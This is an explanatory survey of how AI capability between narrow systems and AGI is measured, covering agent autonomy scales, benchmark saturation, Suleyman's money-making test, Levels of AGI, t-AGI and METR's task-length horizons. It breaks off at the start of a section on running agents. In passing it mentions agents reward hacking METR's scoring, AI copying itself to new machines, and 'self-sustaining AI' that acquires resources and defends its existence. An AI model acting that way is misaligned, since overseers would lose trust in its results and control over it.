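# Measuring AI between narrow systems and general intelligence: autonomous action and other intermediate capabilities

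## Why the range between narrow and general AI needs its own measures

For most of its history, artificial intelligence (AI) research produced narrow systems, each built for one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go but cannot play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at the opposite end of the range. It is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though researchers still dispute the exact definition.

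Most of the AI that people now use falls between narrow systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI). A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text. It can draft a contract or write a computer program, but it may fail at a chore that any office worker can do. Abilities in this range are intermediate capabilities, broader than a single skill but short of AGI. The one that gets the most attention is the ability to carry out a multi-step project unaided, which is close to what the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman calls artificial capable intelligence.

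### Agents and scaffolds

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions and respond to their results. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same working definition and gives running code and sending messages as typical actions.

A chatbot without tools can only suggest restaurants to call, but an agent can try to book the table itself. If someone asks for a table for six on Friday, the model first plans to find restaurants near the office, check which have room and book one. It then searches the web, opens the first booking page and finds that the restaurant takes parties of at most four. That result goes back into the model, which tries the next restaurant, and so on until the agent gets a confirmation or gives up.

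The model only produces text. Software around it, called a scaffold, turns that text into clicks and commands, feeds back the results and stores notes during long jobs. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and changing the scaffold can change the result substantially. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on a set of unfamiliar puzzles called ARC-AGI-3 with the company's own scaffold and 62.7% with the test's standard one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

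By November 2026, the leading agents could finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, according to new tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Yet inside OpenAI, agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research assignments without human help (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*). When the research group Epoch AI tried six top models on its own work, none met its standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

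These results come from the same autumn but differ greatly. Much of the gap probably comes from how each exercise defined a task and success.

### Difficulty, breadth and autonomy

When people discuss how advanced an AI system is, they often conflate how hard a task it can do, how many kinds of task it can do, and how much it does without a person. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade these separately on scales from 0 to 5 and add a scale for the system's impact on its surroundings. Their closest scale to difficulty is goal complexity, which rises with the number of subgoals the system has to balance and put in order.

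| System | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car has the highest autonomy of the four graded systems, but it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5 could handle requests from many fields, but it responded only when prompted and could not act on its own answers. AlphaGo gets only a 2 for goal complexity despite its superhuman play, because it pursues the single goal of winning, so "difficulty" can mean either how hard a goal is to achieve or how complex a system's goals are. The grades are the judgement of two researchers and should not be averaged, but they show that a system can rank high on one property and low on another.

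Autonomy is the property that people most often confuse with capability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they argue that developers can choose it. In their example, a user asks an agent for a study of generative AI's effect on the American economy. At the lowest of five levels, the user is an operator who plans the work while the agent suggests search terms. At the middle level, the user is a consultant, and the agent plans and does the research but stops for comments. At the highest level, the user only observes. The model and its tools stay the same, so the agent is equally capable at every level. An agent can also have a lot of autonomy and very little capability. For example, one whose only tool is a calculator could run all day without supervision.

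*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) turns the same distinction into a governance scheme, with one scale for what an agent can technically do and another for how much its owner allows. Usage data also show that people give the same product very different amounts of freedom. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users may have been more trusting to begin with, so these figures do not prove that trust grew with use.

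METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A two-hour rating can be mistaken for the agent's running time, but agents that succeed are typically several times faster.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These can show what an agent achieves without help, but not how often it would ask for help if it could, or how much freedom people will give it.

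### Scores that run out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. For years the best known for language models was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Random guessing scores 25%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a system that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results. The benchmark had saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too high for it to distinguish between them.

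*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturation index for benchmarks. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap, roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. It equals 1 when the two scores tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and older benchmarks tended to have a higher index.

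The "nearly half" finding is less certain than it looks because it depends on how the method counts questions. To stop a few giant benchmarks from dominating, the method treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the top model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-ranked model scores 88%. If the test is counted as 100 questions, the noise is about 4.4 points, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, which is high saturation. If all 10,000 are counted, the noise is 0.44 points, R is 4.5 and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues checked this choice, the ranking of benchmarks hardly moved, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band of the index. They also found that keeping test questions private gave no protection against saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

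Saturation can be good news if the test was sound and the models have mastered the task. But researchers then write a harder test whose scores have no fixed relation to the old ones, so the two sets of results can't be combined into one long-term measure of progress. MMLU's successor, Humanity's Last Exam, appeared in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4%. That score doesn't measure how much harder the new exam is. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the older example of someone watching speech-recognition scores in 2013, who might have guessed the 2015 scores but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

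A yes-or-no test for AGI returns "no" until a system passes, so it doesn't show whether systems are improving or how close they are to passing. Even a pass may not settle whether a system is AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about that model. ARC-AGI-3's organisers replied that saturating their benchmark doesn't prove AGI, because closed puzzle environments lack the open-endedness of the real world, Live Science reported.

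### The price of long tasks

Testing agents on the long, open-ended work that people do would help, but it is expensive even before an AI attempts the tasks. A fair comparison needs a human baseline, which is the time or score of people who attempt the same tasks. Lee notes that METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for the month it would take.

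Running the agents costs money too. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) reports that an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, cost about $20,000. At that price, nobody repeats the experiment hundreds of times to get a reliable average. METR's existing tasks are mostly shorter, but evaluating a model on them still takes at least one to two weeks. METR runs each task six times, repairs whatever breaks, and has people check suspicious runs for reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the task as intended.

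Someone also has to decide whether the work was good. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests more easily than whether a research plan was worth following, which people often disagree about even when a colleague wrote the plan. Test builders prefer tasks that a machine can score, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this tilts benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from the mess of real jobs. Developers can also train on clear-cut tasks because, as Kapoor and colleagues write, a task "specified precisely enough to benchmark is also specified precisely enough to optimize for". Benchmarks can therefore overstate an agent's ability, but they can also understate it, as when a capable agent fails because a website asked it to prove that it was human.

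### Construct validity

The issue here is construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from personality testing, where nobody can observe a trait directly, so testers must infer it from something they can measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into steps. A task, such as school word problems, represents an abstract ability, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning. A metric, such as exact match, scores the answers, and the score supports a claim about the ability. Any of these steps can fail. For example, if a benchmark borrows its questions from an exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model may do well on it and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

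Twenty-nine reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper. The papers also stop at 2024, so the review describes the practices that agent testing inherited more than current agent testing.

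For intermediate capabilities the problem is worse, because the systems are so uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls their abilities "jagged" because the systems excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. Success at one hard task is therefore weaker evidence of competence at related tasks than it would be for a person. According to figures in TechRadar, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor the training of a model, but at only 25% of those to write software for running finished models. In METR's November tests, models that do well at programming also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An overall score for "autonomous work" thus depends heavily on which work the testers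 pick. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure even while they improve.

### Who relies on the measures, and the kinds of evidence

In April 2026 The Indian Express described AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart of task lengths, and AI companies competing to top it. Forecasters extrapolate from such charts, and governments use them for regulation and early warning. These groups do not all need the same information. An investor mostly wants to know how well an agent usually performs, whereas an official watching for danger needs to know the most it can do under favourable conditions. A benchmark average is a poor guide to that maximum.

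Attempts to measure the middle range began with definitions and scales of levels. Controlled test suites came next, especially those that rate tasks by how long a human expert needs, and critics have described what such ratings leave out. Other researchers test how well systems learn on unfamiliar problems, or combine the results of many benchmarks into one score. Some have given agents real money, a shop to run or paid freelance jobs. Developers and governments watch for specific dangerous capabilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself to new computers or automate AI research. Workplace records, the newest kind of evidence, show what agents finish when the job matters to someone, and forecasters can use them to check their projections.

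## Definitions and levels proposed on paper

Mustafa Suleyman proposed artificial capable intelligence (ACI) and a test for it in 2023. He thought the technology industry was too focused on the distant prospect of AGI and needed a nearer goal. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023) quotes Bloomberg's description of ACI as programs that can set goals and achieve complex tasks "with minimal human intervention".

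### The modern Turing test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person exchanges written messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Suleyman objects that a good imitation of human writing reveals little about what a system can do. He told Bloomberg that the test shows nothing about whether a system can plan, Fortune (2023) reported. His replacement tests for "a meaningful impact in the world", regardless of whether the machine is intelligent "as such", as Information Age quotes him.

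In Analytics India Magazine's wording, the AI is told to "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with $100,000. It has to research a business opportunity, draw up blueprints for a product, find a manufacturer on a site such as Alibaba, write the listing and sell the item on Amazon or Walmart.com. Growing the money tenfold takes more than three doublings, so even if every item sold for twice its full cost, the agent would have to sell out its whole stock four times in those few months.

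"Minimal human intervention" allows people to help, but Bloomberg's summary does not say how. Some help is unavoidable, because an AI model cannot legally open a bank account or sign a contract with a factory. Other help would spoil the result. For example, a person who vetoes the agent's two worst product ideas deserves part of the credit for the million dollars. Anyone running the test would need to list the permitted help in advance and log every intervention.

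Suleyman expected an AI to pass the test within about two years, but he was still waiting in January 2026. According to TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a ‘test’ for Sam Altman*, he wrote on X that ACI was the next big milestone on the way to AGI and asked whether an agent could take $100,000 and "legally turn it into $1M". The word "legally" is new and rules out fraud. The post left out the retail platform and the deadline. Without a deadline the test is trivial, since an index fund growing 7% a year turns $100,000 into $1 million in 34 years, so he presumably still had the original conditions in mind.

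### Luck, markets and a single result

The obvious problem is that an agent could pass by luck. A commenter on the Language Log post pointed out that nearly all novelty gifts fail, but one that catches a trend can make a fortune. Suppose that an agent with no business sense has a 2% chance of passing. If 50 developers each enter such an agent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and everyone will hear about the one that passed. The best solution is to repeat the test. Another commenter, Kenny Easwaran, wrote that anyone who could *reliably* turn $100,000 into a million would soon amass great wealth and power. Such an agent would pass three times out of three by luck only eight times in a million. But three attempts would mean staking $300,000 on one model, which may be out of date by the end.

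A pass-or-fail result also discards most of the information. An agent that finishes with $900,000 fails, and so does one that loses everything in a week. The result doesn't show whether the agent picked a poor product or couldn't get a supplier to answer. Organisers could solve most of this by publishing the final balance and the stages that the agent completed. Suleyman's defenders can also say that he wanted an alarm, for which a pass-or-fail result is enough. Easwaran took this view, describing the test as a way to tell whether a system will make a big difference in the world by itself. That seems fair, although a pass-or-fail result cannot track progress.

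The difficulty of a test set in a retail market also changes with the competition. If hundreds of agents search the same sales data for gaps in the market, they will copy each other's products, bid up the price of advertising and shrink everyone's margins. An agent that passes one year could fail the next without having got any worse. A fairer test would give human sellers, this year's agent and last year's agent the same starting money, run them over the same months and compare their earnings, because competition would then affect all of them.

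Earnings depend on the product as well as the agent. Two equally able agents might earn different amounts because one sold a garlic press and the other a phone case, or because one agent's factory shipped late. Suleyman could fairly answer that choosing the product and the supplier is part of the job, but no choice removes the risk of a late shipment. Giving every agent identical goods to sell would isolate selling skill, but it would remove the research and design that made the test interesting.

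Language Log's own objection is harder to answer. Many capable people would refuse to play this game or would play it badly, and lawyers could just as well define ACI as the ability to manage a lawsuit. Easwaran concedes most of the point by treating the test as one of consequences, not intelligence. Passing would show that an agent can build one kind of online business, but an agent that failed might still be able to do other work well. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a far smaller trial, in which an agent ran an app business for 24 hours and earned no new revenue.

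### Levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind reviewed nine definitions, including ACI. They liked ACI's focus on complex tasks that people value, but thought the money-making version too narrow and warned that an AI with profit as its only target might pursue it in harmful ways. Their framework, Levels of AGI, uses a grid instead of a single threshold.

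They built the grid on six principles:

- A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works inside. Consciousness and humanlike thought are therefore not requirements.
- It should cover both generality (how many kinds of task) and performance (how well).
- It should require cognitive tasks but not physical ones. The cognitive tasks include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
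- A demonstration of ability should be enough, because law or public opinion may keep a capable system out of use.
- The test tasks should have ecological validity, meaning that they resemble things people value in real life, even if a computer cannot easily score them.
- It should mark stages along the way, as the car industry's levels of driving automation do.

The rows of the grid are levels of performance, and the two columns are narrow and general systems.

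| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not applicable | calculator | paid crowds of online workers |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
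| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none |

From level 2 up, systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill, so only fluent, literate adults count when the task is writing English. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. In September 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but it was weaker at most other tasks and so counted as Emerging. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI comes closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and they place Suleyman's ACI at that level too. They have since renamed level 4, which was originally "Virtuoso".

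### Where GPT-6 Astra belongs

GPT-6 Astra is harder to place than ChatGPT was. It scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, according to Live Science. It also beat the human standard for efficient play on 96% of levels in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. That result matters a lot here because learning new skills is one of the grid's requirements. But it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business work across several applications. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, found it worse than its predecessor at customer support and at reasoning over long documents.

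Level 1 is clearly too low for this system. Competent AGI looks like the best fit, since Astra is far above the median skilled adult in mathematics and learns unfamiliar puzzles efficiently. But this is a judgement, because the levels are defined by percentiles and benchmark scores don't show where a system ranks among people. Without results from office workers on the same tasks, nobody can tell whether 41.4% on AutomationBench is above or below their median.

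Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but short of 100%. Astra would do better if the list were mostly mathematics and programming, and might drop back to the Emerging level if it were mostly office chores.

Two of the principles conflict. Astra deserves credit for its near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score with OpenAI's own scaffold if a demonstration of ability is enough, but its much lower score with the standard scaffold may be the better guide if tests should resemble ordinary use. Morris and colleagues met the same difficulty with the image generator DALL-E 2, which they rated Expert but thought might be only Competent in practice because most people could not write good enough prompts.

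### Two scales of autonomy

The grid does not cover autonomy, for which Morris and colleagues made a separate scale. Their levels describe the AI's role, whereas the scale by Feng and colleagues describes the role left to the user. *Defining AI Agents* lists the two together, and the comparison shows how easily people using different scales could misunderstand each other.

| Level | The AI's role (Morris and colleagues) | The user's role (Feng and colleagues) |
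|---|---|---|
| 0 | no AI | no such level |
| 1 | tool | operator |
| 2 | consultant | collaborator |
| 3 | collaborator | consultant |
| 4 | expert | approver |
| 5 | agent | observer |

On the DeepMind scale, a tool handles mundane parts of a task that a person controls, as a grammar checker does. A consultant does more substantial work, such as summarising a set of documents, but only when someone calls on it. A collaborator works as an equal. An expert leads the work while people guide it or do subtasks, and an agent is fully autonomous. On Feng and colleagues' scale, "consultant" means almost the reverse, because the user is the consultant and the AI leads. A company buying a "consultant-level" system could therefore get one that waits for orders or one that plans the whole project.

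Morris and colleagues hold that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not require anyone to use them. In 2023 they guessed that full autonomy would become practical at around Exceptional AGI. People have since given considerable freedom to agents below that level, for example by letting Claude Code run without approving each step.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability more sharply. At their level 2, the user and agent divide the work, and the user can take over at any time. At level 4, the agent interrupts the user only when it hits an obstacle, such as a missing password, or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5, the user's only control is an emergency off-switch.

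They also sketch a way to measure autonomy, which they call assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it is at level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, it tries again with a standby user who gives approvals, as at level 4. The user does more in each round until the agent succeeds. For example, an agent might complete 65% of its tasks alone, 75% with approvals and 85% with advice as well. It would be at level 3 if the pass mark were 80%, but at level 5 if the pass mark were 60%.

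The procedure does not fit well with their definition, which treats autonomy as a design choice. An incompetent agent will fail the solo round, but so will a capable one whose developer has told it to stop for approval, and the grade alone cannot distinguish them. Repeating every task with more and more help is also expensive, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

Tests like Suleyman's can miss risky systems if they require full autonomy. Some companies' safety rules treat an AI's ability to earn money on its own as a warning sign. If one agent can do this unaided and another needs a single click of approval, only the first would pass a strict test, although the risks are similar.

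### Human time and t-AGI

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed in 2023 that generality should have a unit, and the unit he chose was time. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. His examples run from one second to one year:

| Time for the human expert | Tasks at which the AI must win |
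|---|---|
| 1 second | answering trivia questions, recognising objects in pictures |
| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text, blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | sitting exams, diagnosing patients, doing online errands |
| 1 day | developing an app, negotiating a business deal, reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | founding a startup, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | basically everything |

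The scale stops at a year because people can almost always divide longer projects into parts. Suleyman's test probably belongs near the one-month row, next to founding a startup. The time limit applies only to the human experts. The AI may take any amount of time and run any number of copies, since Ngo expected that a system able to do a task at all could usually do it cheaply. He also extended the idea to groups, defining a (t,n)-AGI as a system that beats any n people working together for time t. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year.

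Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. He chose time because he thought staying coherent over a long task was especially hard for AI. Long tasks take AI systems further from their training data, and developers can gather fewer examples of such tasks. He thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at any computer task that takes an office worker ten minutes. He expected the best humans to remain better at pursuing a plan over several days.

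One good objection from readers was that "one second" doesn't count the preparation beforehand. The physicist Edward Witten can answer some string theory questions in a second, but only because he has spent years thinking about the subject. Ngo replied that questions so closely tied to one expert's own research make an unfair comparison.

The other objection was that tasks of equal length can differ enormously in difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but the second requires building up ideas that nobody has written down. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, and claimed only that it would master them closer together in time than people would otherwise expect.

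That is a modest claim, and checking it would require a list of most cognitive tasks at each length, which does not exist. METR's time horizon is a measurement related to t-AGI that avoids the need for such a list by timing people on a fixed set of tasks.

### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff five levels of AI capability. Level 1, chatbots, can hold conversations. Level 2, reasoners, can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools. Level 3, agents, can act for a user over several days. Level 4, innovators, can help with invention, and level 5, organizations, can do the work of an entire organization. OpenAI placed itself at level 1, close to level 2.

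The names are easy to remember, and they show what the company hoped to build. The ladder is a weaker scale than Ngo's because each step grades a different ability: conversation, then reasoning, then sustained action, then originality. Systems won't necessarily climb the steps in order. For example, AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than the top scientists, which helps with discovery, but it can't hold a conversation.

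Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, criticizes ladders of this kind for describing progress without measuring it. He proposes ten numerical scales and a formula to combine them. On the autonomy scale, a system's raw score is the average over all tasks of min(a/H, 1), where a is the number of actions it takes without interruption and H is a cap. With H at 100, a system that finishes a job in 20 actions scores 0.2, while one that needs 100 actions for the same job scores 1. A system can therefore raise its score by taking unnecessary actions. Calculating the score precisely doesn't help if the number of uninterrupted actions is a poor proxy for autonomy, and Chojecki's demonstrations use synthetic data.

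### Ten abilities and a percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which many modern intelligence tests follow, to specify those abilities. Psychologists developed the theory using a statistical method called factor analysis. The method finds groups of tests on which people's scores tend to rise and fall together, which suggests that the tests in each group draw on the same underlying ability.

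Hendrycks and colleagues give ten abilities 10 points each, so a system with 100 points is an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
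| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories. A typical storage question tests whether the model can recall the plot of a film the user showed it last weekend. Developers work around this weakness by feeding the model huge amounts of text at the start of each task. Hendrycks and colleagues think this takes a lot of computation and is unsuited to work that builds up over days or weeks. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that people can mistake them for general ability. The figures are dated, because GPT-5 is well behind the models of late 2026.

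Autonomous action carries little weight in the score. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as recognising letters, and no ability on the list corresponds to carrying a project through. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. They define "self-sustaining AI", which can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, as a separate category that could arrive before or after AGI.

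Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the abilities equally and add up the points. A system could therefore score 90 without being able to store any new long-term memories, and they concede that it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the sum with a family of averages that give weak abilities more influence. If each ability score x runs from 0 to 1, the average is (mean of xᵖ)^(1/p). With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives 57% for GPT-5 and 27% for GPT-4. With p = 0.5 the results fall to about 49% and 15%. As p approaches 0, both fall to zero, because each model scores zero on at least one ability.

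This treats an amnesiac system more realistically, but it makes the result sensitive to small changes in scoring. If a grader gave GPT-5 one point for memory storage, the ordinary total would rise from 57 to 58, and the average at p = 0 from zero to about 49%. Hendrycks and colleagues give graders descriptions and examples instead of a fixed set of questions, and they expect different people to arrive at different scores. The lack of fixed questions makes the definition harder to train against than an ordinary benchmark, but a change of a few points may reflect only a change of grader.

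### From definitions to measurements

A definition can give people a shared vocabulary, which is useful even if no one agrees on the scores. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) grades the risk of agents that companies build for their own use. It adopts the five user roles from Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. Such scales have a long history outside AI. For example, Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment by remote control.

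Definitions also show where tests are missing. Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with a list of ten cognitive abilities. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, name five where the gap in testing is widest: learning, metacognition, attention, social cognition and executive functions, which include planning. The list of ten differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who have no separate entry for attention or metacognition but give 10 points each to mathematics and speed.

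Two reasonable definitions of AGI can lead to opposite verdicts on the same system. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several definitions. The claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under the Levels of AGI, the ten-ability score and definitions based on learning new skills. It was undecided under economic definitions for lack of evidence about AI replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems might change some of the verdicts.

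The choice of comparison group alone can determine which level a system reaches. "Levels of AGI" compares a system with skilled adults, but Burnell and Kelly propose a representative sample of all adults. A model that programs as well as a weak professional would fall below the 50th percentile of the first group but near the top of the second, because most adults cannot program.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

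These differences explain why the public argument about AGI keeps repeating. In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra rejected a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition and called for clearer milestones. By that spring, the physicist who invented the term and the chief executive of Nvidia had both said that AGI was here, while the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. GPT-6 Astra beat that score within months, but the argument continued. Toner (2026) thinks the term stopped being useful in 2022, when ChatGPT proved to be clearly general but not human-level in most ways.

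To turn a definition into a measurement, Burnell and Kelly propose testing AI systems on a broad range of tasks that developers have not seen, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and finding where each system falls in the range of human results. In 2023, Morris and colleagues had left the tasks and pass marks for others to settle. In March 2026, Google DeepMind was still offering $200,000 in prizes for designing the tests.

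## Measuring AI by the length of task it can finish

A year earlier, METR had found a workable version of such a test for software and AI research, where it could hire people to do the same work and have a program mark the results. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model has a given chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's March 2025 announcement, explains that length seemed worth measuring because agents often had the skills for each step of a job but struggled to carry out many steps in sequence.

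To estimate a horizon, METR collects tasks, times people on them, runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the results.

### The tasks

The original set of 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) came from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | picking the file most likely to contain a password |
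| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | repairing a language model whose internal table of words someone has scrambled |

METR wrote the SWAA questions, which take people seconds, so that its chart could start with early models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. HCAST's easiest tasks take about a minute, which is too long for those models. The question writers finished all 71 drafts before trying any on a model, so that they could not favour or trip up the AI. They then dropped five that more than one person had failed.

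HCAST covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and some general reasoning. One of its one-minute tasks is to look up a fact on Wikipedia. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. RE-Bench consists of open-ended problems in machine-learning research.

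A long task has to be a single piece of work that can't be split into independent parts. METR therefore counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could each solve one in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### Timing the people

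METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents, while METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. It paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than others. The 2025 results are based on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining n times, which is the nth root of their product. If one programmer needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to a single very slow person, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted the AI's results better.

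The other two sources needed different methods. METR's own staff timed the SWAA questions with a web app, because the usual set-up adds several seconds of overhead, too much for a question that takes two seconds to answer. For RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could. Every RE-Bench task therefore counts as eight hours long, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

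These human times are rough. Discarding failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who gave up might have needed far longer. The people METR hires can skew the times in the other direction, because they are new to each project, like a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 29% of the tasks in METR's later set as having no usable human time and relying on an expert's estimate instead. METR (2026) calculated in a March note that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of four. A task that an expert puts at eight hours could easily take two hours or 32.

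Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for the people who attempted the tasks, as if they were another AI model. It was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers think this estimate is too low, because the pay scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or for giving up and moving on to a task that suited them better. But people given eight hours clearly do not finish every eight-hour task, so a model with an eight-hour horizon would be closer to human performance than its 50% success rate on those tasks suggests.

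### Running the agents

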